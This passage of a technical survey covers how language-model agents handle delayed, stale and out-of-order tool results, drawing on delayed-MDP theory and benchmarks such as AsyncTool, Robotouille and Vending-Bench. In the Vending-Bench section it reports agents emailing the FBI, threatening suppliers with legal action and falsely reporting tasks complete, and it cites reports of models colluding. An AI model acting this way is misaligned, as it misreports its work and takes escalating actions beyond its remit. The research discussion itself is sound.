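The clock also lets the grader check when the agent acted. Gaia2 accepts a timed action from 5 seconds before its due time to 25 seconds after it. If an action should follow an event immediately, the task's author sets the due time 2 seconds after the event. The announcement of version 2 would then be due at second 42, and the grader would accept it from second 37 to second 67. This tolerance allows for some variation in generation time. But an announcement at second 38 would also pass the timing check, even though some customers were still using version 1.

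Gaia2's clock stops during outages and rate limits, but the provider's speed otherwise affects the score. The clock also stops between the agent's report to the user and the user's next instruction, so a slow user has no effect. The clock doesn't add delays to tool calls. Gaia2's tools are Python functions that work on data in memory, so the delays come mainly from the model and from scheduled events.

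To simulate slow tools, a designer would have to choose how long each call takes and add that time to the clock. For example, She and colleagues draw each duration from a gamma distribution, which describes the total time of several independent stages, such as stopping an old copy and starting a new one. With the shape parameter they chose, the standard deviation is only about 22% of the mean, or roughly 8 seconds for an update that averages 35 seconds. A gamma distribution is not heavy-tailed, so a simulator that used it for every tool would miss the rare, very long calls that take up most of the tool time in real logs. Drawing durations from such logs would be more realistic.

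### Releasing results when conditions are met

Zeng and colleagues control the order of events but not how long they take. In Async-RBench, a program called the scenario controller collects the subagents' results and holds each one until the task reaches a chosen state. It may wait, for example, until the main agent has received another result or written a particular file. The controller adds at most one new result to each request to the model. The main agent then has one to four responses in which to deal with that result before the next one can arrive.

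Suppose a subagent watches the service update and reports that version 2 is live. To test how the main agent handles stale results, the controller could hold this report until the colleague had ordered a return to version 1. Every agent would then receive an outdated report, whether it took a second or a minute to respond. With natural timing, a fast agent might read the report while it was still true, and the run would not test how it handles stale results.

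Holding results can cause a deadlock, for example when the controller is waiting for the agent to write a file and the agent is waiting for the report before writing it. Zeng and colleagues therefore set a maximum holding time, after which the controller releases the result anyway and logs the exception. If the main agent ends the run before the result arrives, it scores zero for that event, although it never had the chance to respond. They acknowledge that this mixes early stopping with errors in handling the result.

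The method cannot test how well an agent judges how long to wait, because when a result arrives depends mainly on progress in the task. Zeng and colleagues also caution that their controlled deliveries may not reflect how results arrive in practice. Their benchmark can measure how well an agent copes with an outdated report, but data from real systems is needed to estimate how often such reports occur.

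## Delayed observation as a decision problem

Researchers studied delayed feedback for decades before language-model agents existed, mainly for robots and networked control systems. *Planning and Learning in Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Walsh, Nouri and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of a Mars rover, which is hard to steer from Earth because signals take so long to arrive. This research defines what an agent needs to know when its feedback is late, and how much the delay worsens the performance of an agent that makes the best use of that knowledge.

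### Markov decision processes

The standard model of step-by-step decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has five parts:

- $S$, the set of states the environment can be in
- $A$, the set of actions the agent can take
- $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$
- $r(s, a)$, the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$
- $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

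A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Its return is the discounted sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$, and the best policy has the highest expected return.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Because of this Markov property, an agent that can see the current state doesn't need to remember earlier states and actions. MDPs normally also assume that the environment doesn't change while the agent is choosing an action. Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) call such processes "pausable" in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*.

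### The augmented state

Suppose every observation arrives $d$ steps late. At step $t$ the agent sees $s_{t-d}$, but its next action will apply to $s_t$. The last observed state is no longer enough to choose that action, because it doesn't reflect the agent's last $d$ actions. In the web service example, if the status page always runs 40 seconds behind, an agent that has just ordered version 2 sees the same page as an agent that has ordered nothing, although only the second should place the order now.

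The solution is to add the missing actions to the state. The augmented state consists of the last observed state and the $d$ actions since:

$$x_t = (s_{t-d},\, a_{t-d},\, a_{t-d+1},\, \dots,\, a_{t-1}).$$

At the next step, $s_{t-d+1}$ replaces $s_{t-d}$, the oldest action drops out, and the newest joins the end. The probabilities for $s_{t-d+1}$ depend only on $s_{t-d}$ and $a_{t-d}$, which are both in $x_t$. The Markov property therefore holds again, and any method for ordinary MDPs applies.

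The agent can also use $x_t$ to calculate how likely each current state is. This set of probabilities is its belief. With a delay of two steps, for example,

$$b(s_t \mid x_t) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s_{t-2}, a_{t-2})\, P(s_t \mid s', a_{t-1}).$$

Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, showed that an MDP with constant or random delays can be turned into an MDP without delays that differs only in the size of its state space. Recent work, including *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), still starts from this construction. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), the construction is widely used when delays are constant or have a known limit.

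### Exponential growth and ways around it

The number of augmented states is $|S| \times |A|^d$. With 100 states, 4 actions and a delay of 3 steps, this is $100 \times 4^3 = 6{,}400$. A delay of 5 steps gives 102,400 augmented states, and a delay of 10 gives about 105 million.

Walsh and colleagues proved that no general conversion to an ordinary MDP can avoid this exponential growth. They also proved that planning with a constant delay is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. In their experiments, planning with augmented states became impractical beyond a delay of 5.

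Learning how the environment behaves is easier than planning in it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) showed that the experience an agent needs doesn't have to grow exponentially with the delay. All the augmented states share the same one-step probabilities $P$, so the agent can learn these once and reuse them.

The simplest way to avoid planning over every augmented state is to do nothing for $d$ steps, until the last observation is up to date, and then act as if there were no delay. A language-model agent with a synchronous interface does much the same whenever it waits for a tool. Walsh and colleagues note that waiting is usually not the best policy and that some environments don't allow it. In Mountain Car, a standard test in which a car has to climb out of a valley, the car keeps rolling while the agent waits.

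An agent can also ignore the delay and treat the last observation as current. This can work if little changes during the delay. But *Reinforcement Learning with Random Delays* (Ramstedt, Bouteiller et al., 2020) found that in fast-moving robot simulations, a standard algorithm used this way did little better than acting at random.

A third approach is to simulate the pending actions to predict the current state, then act on that prediction. Walsh and colleagues proved that this gives the best policy in polynomial time if the environment is finite and deterministic. It can also work with learned predictions. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (Derman, Dalal and Mannor, 2021) tested such a method with delays of up to 25 steps, including on Atari games. The method outperformed both a standard algorithm and one that used augmented states in 39 of 42 experiments.

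But a single prediction discards information. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (Liotet, 2023) showed that in some environments no policy based on a prediction can match the best policy based on the full augmented state. For instance, even if version 2 is most likely live, a small chance that a colleague has reversed the update could be a good reason to check before announcing it.

Prediction can also be implicit. In *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation*, Liotet, Maran and colleagues (2022) trained one agent without delay, then trained a second to copy its actions using only augmented states. With a delay of 5 steps, the second agent learned faster than nearly all the alternatives they tested.

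### Late observations and late actions

A constant delay before an action takes effect poses the same problem as a constant delay in observation. With an observation delay of three steps, the agent knows the state from three steps ago and the three actions it has taken since. With an action delay of three steps, it knows the current state, but its three previous actions have yet to take effect, so its new action will apply to the state three steps from now. In both cases, the agent must choose an action for a state that is three known actions past the last state it observed.

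The two delays also add up, so with an observation delay of 2 and an action delay of 3, the augmented state needs five actions. In *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) also count the agent's decision time and note that only the total delay matters. For the web service, a status page that runs 40 seconds behind therefore requires the same prediction as an update that takes 40 seconds to go live.

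Liotet describes two exceptions. If rewards arrive on time while observations are late, the agent can infer something about the current state from the reward. And if the agent takes longer than one step to decide, a new observation can arrive before the agent has chosen its previous action, so one of the pending actions is still unknown.

### The cost of a delay

Liotet proved that the best achievable return never rises as a constant delay gets longer, provided that the process starts the same way. An agent with the shorter delay can ignore its newest information and act as if the delay were longer. If the environment is deterministic, the delay need not reduce the return, because the agent can calculate the current state exactly.

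The cost therefore comes from events that the agent can't predict. Suppose each step has an independent 10% chance of an unpredicted change. The chance of no such change during a delay of three steps is

$$0.9^3 = 0.729.$$

Anokin and colleagues give a bound of the same form. In the worst environments, the reward lost over $t$ steps grows at least in proportion to $t(1 - p^d)$, where $p$ measures how predictable a single step is. With $p = 0.9$ and $d = 3$, $1 - p^d$ is 0.271.

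Derman and colleagues worked out the loss exactly for a small example. The environment has two states and switches between them with probability $p$ at each step, whatever the agent does. The agent earns 1 for choosing the action that matches the state and 0 otherwise. With a delay of $m$ steps, the best fixed rule earns an average of

$$\frac{1 + (2p - 1)^m}{2}$$

per step. For $p = 0.9$ and $m = 3$ this is 0.756. It is slightly higher than 0.729 because two unexpected events can cancel each other out. As the delay grows, the average falls toward 0.5, which is what the agent would earn by guessing.

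A single extra step of delay can also cause a large loss. Chen and colleagues constructed a task in which a delay of $d$ steps doesn't reduce the agent's reward, but a delay of $d + 1$ steps reduces it sharply. The agent can earn a reward at only one moment, and the right action depends on which of two states the task started in. With the shorter delay, the agent learns the starting state just in time, but with the longer one it has to guess and is wrong half the time.

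### Random delays

When delays vary, the agent also needs to know the age of each observation, meaning the number of steps since the environment was in the observed state. The agent needs the age to work out which of its actions the observation already reflects. Otherwise, it may count an action twice or leave one out. Ramstedt and colleagues therefore include the delays in the augmented state, along with the last observation and the last $K$ actions, where $K$ is the largest possible total delay.

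To see the effect of variation alone, suppose that the delay is either 1 or 5 steps with equal probability, so that the average is still 3. Each observation carries a time stamp, and each step again has a 10% chance of an unpredicted change. The average chance of no such change is

$$\frac{0.9^1 + 0.9^5}{2} \approx \frac{0.900 + 0.590}{2} = 0.745.$$

A delay that is equally likely to be 1 or 5 steps gives a slightly higher value than the 0.729 for a constant delay of 3. Compared with the constant delay, an observation that arrives after 1 step gains 0.171, while one that arrives after 5 loses only 0.139. Variability therefore need not make an agent's information worse. It can still do harm if there is a deadline of, for example, 4 steps, which the constant delay always meets and the variable delay misses half the time.

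Without the time stamp, the agent's accuracy depends on how the state normally changes. If the state normally moves on at every step, the agent has to guess whether to predict one step ahead or five. Its best guess is one step, which is right only when the observation is fresh and nothing unexpected has happened, or $0.5 \times 0.9 = 45\%$ of the time. If the state normally stays the same, the agent doesn't need to know the observation's age to make its best guess, and is still right 74.5% of the time. But it can't distinguish a 90% chance of being right from a 59% chance, so it can't tell when another check would be most useful.

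Liotet calls delays without time stamps anonymous. In 2023 he knew of no reinforcement-learning research on anonymous delays in observations or actions.

### Observations that overtake each other

Random delays can also change the order in which observations arrive. Many models exclude this with an ordering assumption. In the version used by Lee and colleagues, the agent may use an observation only after it has received and used all the earlier ones. In their example, the observation of state 1 arrives at step 3, state 3's at step 4 and state 2's at step 5. At step 4 the agent has to keep using state 1, even though it has already received the observation of state 3.

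The agent moves forward by at most one observation per step, so it can't catch up after a slow one, and the age of its information never falls. Lee and colleagues go further and hold every observation until it reaches the maximum delay. This turns a random delay into a constant one, so existing methods for constant delays work unchanged.

An agent that holds every observation until the maximum delay has passed acts on older information than one that always uses the newest observation available. Suppose the environment sends an observation at every step, and each independently has an equal chance of taking 1 or 5 steps to arrive. Suppose also that each step has a 10% chance of a change the agent can't predict. An agent that uses the newest observation has information that is one step old half the time and two steps old a quarter of the time. The chance that nothing unpredicted has happened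 since that observation averages 0.822. If the agent holds everything for five steps, the chance is 0.590. These figures assume that the agent predicts perfectly from the information it has. In simulated robot tasks where agents had to learn, with maximum delays of 5, 10 and 20 steps, the method of Lee and colleagues outperformed the alternatives they tried, some of which used newer information.

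An agent can safely use only the newest observation if each observation shows the whole state. If each shows only part of the state, an older observation that arrives late may contain information the newer one lacks. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (Karamzade, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this case. When a late observation arrives, the agent corrects its estimate of the state at the time the observation describes, then recalculates every later estimate. This requires time stamps and a store of recent observations.

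### Observations that never arrive

Chen and colleagues also studied observations that are lost for good. The agent keeps its last observed state and a list of the actions it has taken since, which can grow without a fixed limit. Learning also becomes harder because the lost states never appear in the agent's records.

Losing an observation does limited damage if another follows soon and the agent knows that one is missing, as Chen and colleagues assume. If half of all observations are lost and the rest take one step to arrive, the chance that no unpredicted change has occurred averages 0.818, almost the same as when half were slow rather than lost.

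Deciding whether to keep waiting is harder when the agent doesn't know whether an observation is late or lost. If delays have a maximum, the agent can treat anything that hasn't arrived by then as lost, but real tools rarely have a useful maximum. An agent that always waited 3.6 minutes, the 99th percentile latency in the TraceLab logs, even when the result arrived sooner, would wait hundreds of times longer than necessary on a typical call and still give up too early on one call in a hundred.

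### What carries over to language-model agents

The papers discussed here don't test language models, so applying their results to language-model agents is an inference. The most useful parallel is the agent's context, which already lists its calls and their results in order. If the agent has ordered version 2 and received a note that the job is still running, the context contains both the last known status and the pending action. An augmented state contains the same information, as long as the harness hasn't removed older entries from the context. Three pending calls add three entries to the context, whereas they would multiply the rows in a table of states by 64.

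It is unclear whether the model uses this information, though researchers have begun to test this directly. Karamzade and colleagues found that agents given a stack of past observations still did not perform reliably under random delays. This gives some reason for doubt, but it is only weak evidence about language models because the agents were trained from scratch for control tasks.

Language-model agents differ from the MDP model in at least two ways. Their turns vary in length, rather than being equal like the steps of an MDP. And because the context often has no timestamps, many of these agents face anonymous delays, which Liotet found had not been studied.

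Most of these models also supply a new observation at every step, whether or not the agent requests one. A tool usually returns one result per call, so if that result is lost, the agent learns nothing more until it makes another call. Each result shows only a small part of the environment, such as one file or one service, so a new result doesn't make the older ones redundant.

The agent also partly controls the length of the delay, since it can run one test instead of the whole suite. Liotet knew of no reinforcement-learning research in which the delay depended on the state or the action, but the model Chen and colleagues published the same year allows this.

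Other people's actions are a further difficulty. The augmented state lists only the agent's own actions, so the probabilities $P$ have to account for a colleague's change to the service as a chance event. A reinforcement-learning agent can estimate these probabilities over thousands of attempts, but a language-model agent may do a task only once, so it has to judge from general knowledge how likely it is that somebody has intervened.

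Liotet's theorem about longer delays applies to the best possible policy. A language model may be far from that policy, so its score could fall by much more than the theory implies. It could also rise, for example if a longer wait led the model to check its work.

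## What agents do when tool results come late

A model's context usually contains the last known results and the actions taken since, which is the information that the theory of delayed decisions requires. Several benchmarks test whether models use it. AsyncTool (Shi et al., May 2026) is the most detailed test with tool calls. Two simulations from 2025, Robotouille and Vending-Bench, replace late tool results with food that takes time to cook and goods that take days to arrive. In all three, agents often act as if something they are waiting for had already happened.

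### How AsyncTool works

Shi and colleagues took 358 single tasks from BFCL v3 and NESTFUL, a benchmark in which later calls need the outputs of earlier ones. The tasks cover 12 areas, such as file systems, stock trading and travel planning. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote them so that each had one fixed order of calls, and human annotators corrected its mistakes. The researchers combined the tasks into 712 sets (252 pairs and 460 triples). About half of the sets combine tasks from the same area.

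The agent reads all the tasks in a set at the start and makes one call per turn. The prompt allows the agent to switch to another task while a result is pending.

AsyncTool scores the agent at three levels. The step level compares individual calls with a reference solution using the F1 score, which is high only if the agent makes most of the required calls and few others. The sub-task score is the share of single tasks the agent completes, with both the right calls and the right final environment state. The task score, which is also the overall score, is the share of task sets in which every task succeeds.

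GPT-4.1 had the best overall score of the 19 models, with F1 scores of 96.2 for choosing functions and 84.1 for filling in their parameters. It completed 67.1% of individual tasks but only 38.1% of whole sets, mostly because every task in a set must succeed for the set to count as complete. If each task succeeded independently 67.1% of the time, the agent would complete about 45% of pairs and 30% of triples, or 35.5% of all sets.

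### A run with two tasks

In one of the paper's examples, the agent has to find the stock symbol of a company called Alpha Tech, check the share price and buy 20 shares. It also has to create a folder called "Projects" in its workspace.

The agent first requests the symbol and is told that the call is still running. It then switches tasks and opens the workspace folder. The reply to this second call also contains the symbol, ALPH. The agent uses the symbol to request the share price, creates the new folder while that request is pending, and places the order once it has the price, making five calls in all without wasting a turn.

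Each result arrives with the reply to the next call, so the delay is one turn. Shi and colleagues don't state the delay in their main experiment, but this example indicates that it was the same.

After placing the order, the agent reports that all tasks are complete, although it has read only that the order is being executed. The paper presents this as a correct run. An agent working for a real investor would need to wait for confirmation, since a broker can reject an order.

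The agent can alternate between the tasks in the example because they have three and two calls. If one task had five calls and the other two, the agent would soon have nothing useful to do while it waited. The prompt requires one call in every response and doesn't offer a way to wait. The agent could make a harmless extra call, because the grader checks only that it made the required ones. But an extra call that changes something, such as a second order for shares, would leave the environment in the wrong state.

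### The cost of delay

To isolate the effect of delay, Shi and colleagues also ran some models with immediate results. The table shows the percentage of sets that three models completed, first with immediate results and then with the delay of the main experiment.

| Tasks in the set | Qwen2.5-7B | GLM-4-9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the same area | 20.0 → 10.0 | 20.8 → 12.5 | 25.0 → 10.0 |
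| Two from different areas | 14.4 → 12.1 | 22.0 → 8.3 | 16.7 → 8.3 |
| Three from the same area | 11.7 → 4.2 | 14.6 → 7.1 | 10.4 → 3.8 |
| Three from different areas | 10.0 → 2.3 | 10.9 → 2.7 | 6.8 → 2.7 |

Every score fell, and across all 712 sets each of these models lost more than half of its successes. A stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, lost only about a fifth, falling from about 40% to 31%. Four models are too few to establish that weaker models generally lose a larger share.

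*Robotouille* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison in a simulated kitchen. GPT-4o completed 47% of the synchronous tasks, in which any food that needed cooking was already cooked. It completed 11% of the asynchronous tasks, in which the agent had to cook, fry or boil food and could do other work meanwhile. This gap overstates the effect of delay because the asynchronous tasks were also longer, with up to 82 steps instead of 63, and included new recipes and equipment.

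The researchers then made cooking instant in three of the asynchronous tasks and changed nothing else. GPT-4o's success rates on them rose from 20%, 30% and 40% to 50%, 60% and 50%, and the average rose from 30% to 53%. This is a fairer comparison, but it is imprecise because each task had only ten versions.

### The cost of extra tasks

Shi and colleagues also measured how scores fell as they added tasks when all results arrived immediately. Qwen2.5-72B completed 50.8% of pairs, 33.7% of triples and 22.0% of sets of four.

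The researchers conclude that difficulty grows nonlinearly with the number of tasks. It would do so even if the tasks didn't interfere with each other, because the agent has to complete all of them. If each task succeeds independently with probability $q$, the agent completes $q^2$ of the pairs and $q^3$ of the triples. A score of 50.8% on pairs implies that $q$ is about 0.713, which predicts 36.2% on triples and 25.8% on sets of four. The measured scores are only a few points lower, so adding a third or fourth task seems to have made the others slightly harder.

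The same calculation works for GPT-4.1 in the delayed setting. Its 48.8% completion rate on pairs predicts 34.1% on triples, and it completed 32.2%. An extra task can even be useful when results are late, because the agent can work on it while it waits.

The calculation is less reliable for weak models, whose successes tend to occur in the same sets. It also can't show how much scores fall when going from one task to two, because Shi and colleagues don't report scores for single tasks.

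### Longer delays

Twelve of the models also ran with three other delay settings, two of them random. The table shows the overall percentage scores of the five strongest models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | Zero or one turn | One turn (main experiment) | One or two turns | Two turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o | 35.5 | 31.7 | 28.8 | 26.5 |
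| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.3 | 32.4 | 29.4 | 25.7 |
| Qwen-Max | 34.4 | 25.6 | 30.2 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 26.3 | 28.9 | 16.6 | 14.6 |
| Average of 12 models | 21.5 | 19.7 | 16.6 | 15.5 |

Average performance fell with each increase in delay, and all twelve models did worse with two turns of delay than with zero or one. This supports Shi and colleagues' claim that longer delays are harder to handle.

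Scores for individual models are less regular. GPT-4.1 did better with a constant delay of one turn than with a random delay that was sometimes zero, and Qwen-Max did better with a delay of two turns than with one. Nearly all the irregularities involve the main experiment. Five of the twelve models have a main score outside the range between their two random-delay scores, although the score for a one-turn delay would be expected to fall within it. Without the main experiment, scores fall steadily for every model except Qwen-Max, whose score rises by only 0.6 points at the end.

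Chance could explain some of this. Shi and colleagues don't report repeated runs, and with 712 sets a score near 30% has a standard error of about 1.7 points. GPT-4.1's unexpected advantage of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. Qwen-Max's gain of 5.2 points is harder to attribute to chance. Its F1 score for choosing functions was also unusually low in the main experiment, at 86.2 compared with about 96 or 97 at shorter and longer delays. Something other than delay probably affected that run, such as a difference in how the model formatted its calls.

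The direction of the effect is fairly well established, but how much each additional turn of delay hurts performance is not. Some of the loss may also occur because agents have no action for waiting. With two tasks and a two-turn delay, an agent that has started both tasks has no useful call to make on its third turn, even if it has understood everything correctly.

### Continuing without the result

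According to Shi and colleagues, weaker models often made the next call in a task before the previous result had arrived. In one example, the agent requested Alpha Tech's stock symbol, read that the call was being executed, and then immediately requested the price of "ATGL", a symbol it had invented. The real symbol was ALPH. If ATGL belonged to another company, the agent could go on to buy the wrong shares.

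In the web service example, the model would read that the update had started and announce that version 2 was live. The model has to treat the notice as a sign that it doesn't yet know the result. This may be harder because of the lack of practice with pending results that Schneider and colleagues describe. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) also points to training on turn-based interaction. This explanation is plausible, but the AsyncTool results don't test it directly.

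Continuing early is sometimes reasonable. Async-RBench, for example, includes cases in which the main agent proceeds on provisional information and has to revise its work when a subagent's report arrives. The agent in the Alpha Tech example had no provisional information and didn't say it was guessing.

GPT-4o made a related error in Robotouille by assuming that meat on a stove was already cooked. It didn't need to remember when cooking had started, because it received a new description of the kitchen at every step. When the researchers added more detail about the kitchen's rules to the prompt, failures from misreading the kitchen's state rose from five to seven across the three tasks they tested. The overall success rate also rose, from 30% to 40%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

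In the asynchronous kitchen, 53% of GPT-4o's failures came mainly from breaking the rule that only one item could be at a cooking or cutting station. Delay contributed only indirectly, because cooking tasks use more stations and so give the agent more chances to break it.

### Forgotten tasks and confused tools

AsyncTool agents also lost track of whole tasks. In one run with three tasks, the agent finished two, never started the third, then reported that everything was complete. Shi and colleagues found this mainly in smaller models and almost never in models with around 70 billion parameters. It happened more often with three tasks than with two.

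In other runs, the agent used a tool that belonged to a different task. The paper's example begins with the same request for Alpha Tech's symbol. The agent then took a sensible next step, opening the workspace folder, but labeled the call as part of the stock task. This kind of error occurs partly because AsyncTool requires the model to label each call with its task. In more serious cases, the agent used the wrong tool altogether, such as booking a flight during a data-processing task, and models often struggled to recover.

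Shi and colleagues give examples of these errors but don't count how often each occurred, so we can't tell how much each one contributed to the drop in scores. Some failures came from unfamiliarity with the format. Adding one successful run to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 1.3% to 6.7%, and Qwen2.5-72B's from 31.0% to 34.6%.

### Misread delivery dates

In AsyncTool, the environment notifies the agent that a result is pending. Real systems may give only an estimate, as in *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which simulates a vending-machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It orders goods by email, and the supplier replies with an expected delivery date. The goods arrive in the agent's storage a few days later, and the agent receives another email confirming this. A subagent, which stands in for a human worker, then puts them in the machine.

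Backlund and Petersson found that failed runs usually began on the morning of an expected delivery, when the agent assumed that the goods had arrived and told the subagent to restock the machine. The delivery wasn't due until later that day, so the subagent reported an error. The agent then looked for some other explanation instead of waiting for the delivery email or checking the storage again, and it often never returned to selling.

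In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet concluded that the business had failed and tried to close it. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In its worst run, o3-mini also mistook goods in transit for delivered ones. It later stopped using the correct format for tool calls and made no valid ones for about 1,300 messages.

Claude 3.5 Haiku made the opposite mistake. It checked its storage only once, before the goods arrived. It then accused the supplier of not sending them and threatened legal action with shorter and shorter deadlines, eventually giving one second's notice. Both mistakes came from relying on an estimate or an old observation instead of checking again.

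In one run, a time stamp helped Gemini 2.0 Flash recover after it had given up on its business. The model noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock, so it tried again and made some sales.

The researchers tested whether agents failed because their memory was full. The harness gave each model only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Across the models, the day this memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the day sales stopped. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales continued for an average of 51 days after its memory was full.

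The evidence about delivery dates comes from reading the records of individual runs, with only five runs per model. It shows that the error occurred in several models and could ruin a run, but not how often a delayed delivery leads to it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final worth, $2,218, even though it sold nothing in one of its runs.

### Using the waiting time

An agent can avoid all these errors and still waste time by doing nothing while it waits. *TIMEARENA* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated household, cooking and laboratory tasks, before most work on late tool results appeared. Some actions, such as washing a teapot, occupy the agent until they are finished, while others, such as boiling water, leave it free to do something else. In one example, making tea and washing clothes takes 46 minutes one after the other, but 25 minutes if the agent makes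 the tea while the washing machine runs.

GPT-4 completed 90% of the cooking sets with one task, 70% with two and 40% with three. It took an average of 76 minutes on the sets of three that it completed. The shortest possible time, averaged over all ten sets, was 52.5 minutes. GPT-4 received the duration of each action when the action began, so uncertainty about the delay doesn't explain the lost time.

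Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues found similar waste in Robotouille. Only 9% of GPT-4o's successful asynchronous runs used the fewest possible steps, compared with 55% of its successful synchronous runs. It sometimes stood idle while food cooked. Idle steps could also make a run fail, because each run ended after 1.5 times the minimum number of steps. GPT-4o succeeded in 16% of runs in which it prioritized the slow parts of a recipe and in 6% of the others. The order of work may not have caused this difference, since easier recipes may also be easier to plan.

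However, switching tasks more often is not enough. In AsyncTool, some of the smaller models switched often but still scored low, while DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus stayed on one task for longer and scored highest among the open models in the main experiment. An agent needs to switch when it has nothing to do on the current task, and to remember where it stopped.

### Newer models

These results describe older models. TimeArena used GPT-4 from November 2023, and the main Robotouille results come from GPT-4o. Vending-Bench's first results are from February 2025. AsyncTool appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2025 and earlier. In its tests, GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 31.3%, lower than the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1.

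Later tests suggest that agents have become better at keeping a simulated business running, but they don't isolate the effect of delay. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a simulated year and adds late or failed deliveries, dishonest suppliers and refund demands. Its developer, Andon Labs, estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) describes a version in which three newer models ran competing machines for a year. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, at $11,182. The best model in the original benchmark had only $2,218, but the two tests differ in length, rules and competition, and a final balance doesn't show whether an agent misread a delivery date.

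In *AutoVend* (2026), an agent manages 20 vending machines with a shared warehouse. It has to order goods early enough to allow for delivery times, and each visit to restock a machine costs money. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a simple rule-based inventory program. Pricing and product choice also affect the results, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from delivery times.

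## Results that are outdated, repeated or out of order

In AsyncTool, a late result was still accurate when it arrived, because nothing else could change during the wait. When other people or agents work in the same environment, the agent also has to decide how it can still use a result. The result may describe an earlier state, repeat something the agent has already dealt with, or cover only part of the job.

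### Five kinds of result

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, give an exact definition of staleness. Suppose an agent reads a resource $R$, such as a file, at step $i$ and receives the observation $o_i$. At a later step $j$, the observation is stale if it is still in the context $C_j$ but a fresh read would return something else:

$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C_j \ \text{ and } \ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

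In the paper's example, an agent that maintains an online shop reads that orders of 100 or more ship free. Someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks about an order of 60, the agent wrongly says the order doesn't qualify.

Other problems come from how a result relates to the results before and after it. The table's examples come from Async-RBench, the benchmark in which a main agent receives reports from subagents.

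| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded | Another result has replaced it as the basis for a decision | A report relies on version 1 of a deployment profile, but version 2 now applies |
| Duplicate | It reports the same completed work as an earlier result and adds nothing | A message that part of an app is finished arrives again after the agent has integrated its tests |
| Partial | It covers only some of what the agent needs | Extracted columns arrive before the full merge of two spreadsheets |
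| Out of order | It arrives after a result that describes a later state | An old offer for a purchase arrives after the agent has saved a new agreement at $42 |

A result can be of more than one kind. The old offer was both out of order and superseded. The shop's threshold was stale but not superseded, because the agent had no newer reading of it.

An agent can't reliably choose between results by their order of arrival. In one recorded run, the report based on version 1 of the profile arrived after version 2, and the agent correctly kept version 2. Conflicting results can also both be right. In another run, the agent had to remove a leaked secret from a Git repository. Scans of the current files and the reachable history found nothing, but a scan of the object database found a copy that no branch pointed to.

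### Noticing that a result is out of date

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents notice outdated information by having three models answer 40 questions from a folder of documents. They changed a sentence that the answer depended on, waited until the agent had read it, and then restored the original. The agent could read the file again before answering.

Without a warning that the file had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly. It answered 26 correctly when the harness added a note about the change, and 36 when the model had to look at a comparison of the old and new text first. When the harness corrected or removed the outdated text in the context, the model answered all 40 correctly. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved in the same order. All three models answered every question correctly when no file changed, so the errors came from the outdated text. The test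 used changes that were likely to alter the answer, so it doesn't show whether a warning would make agents overreact to harmless changes.

Time stamps could in principle let an agent judge how far to trust an old result. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar et al., 2025) tested 18 models on conversations that ended with a question. The model could answer from an earlier tool result or call the tool again, and human annotators had judged which was better. Even with time stamps, no model scored above 65%, where guessing scores 50%. Most models reacted to time stamps by calling tools more often, including when the old answer was still good. The theory of random delays requires an agent to know the age of each observation, but these models often had that information and didn't use it. Further training on such conversations raised the scores of several small open models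 considerably.

### When to change nothing

An agent that restarted after every change would also do badly. Zeng and colleagues point out that ignoring a result that invalidates earlier work leaves files the evidence no longer supports. Redoing work the result doesn't affect can repeat side effects, discard files the agent has already verified, and use up calls it needs for the rest of the task.

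Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, give an example of two changes that produce the same version number. An agent reads that a snapshot of some data has passed validation and is at version 17, so it prepares to put the snapshot into use. An update to an audit field or a new, failed validation would each move the snapshot to version 18, but only the failed validation would disqualify it from use. A guard that blocks the action whenever the version changes would block it in both cases, while one that tests the actual conditions for using the snapshot would block it only after the failed validation.

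The researchers compared these guards on a PostgreSQL database. In trials with harmless changes, the version guard blocked 80% of actions and the condition guard blocked none. Neither allowed an unsafe write in the situations that the conditions covered. But the condition guard missed all five additional hazards that the researchers had left out of the conditions, so its advantage in precision depends on a complete list of what matters.

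A model can sometimes make this judgment without a list. In *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the harness showed each agent which object another agent had changed and the object's new value, and the agent decided whether the change affected its work. The agents, which ran on an inexpensive model, misjudged this in 5 of 100 trials.

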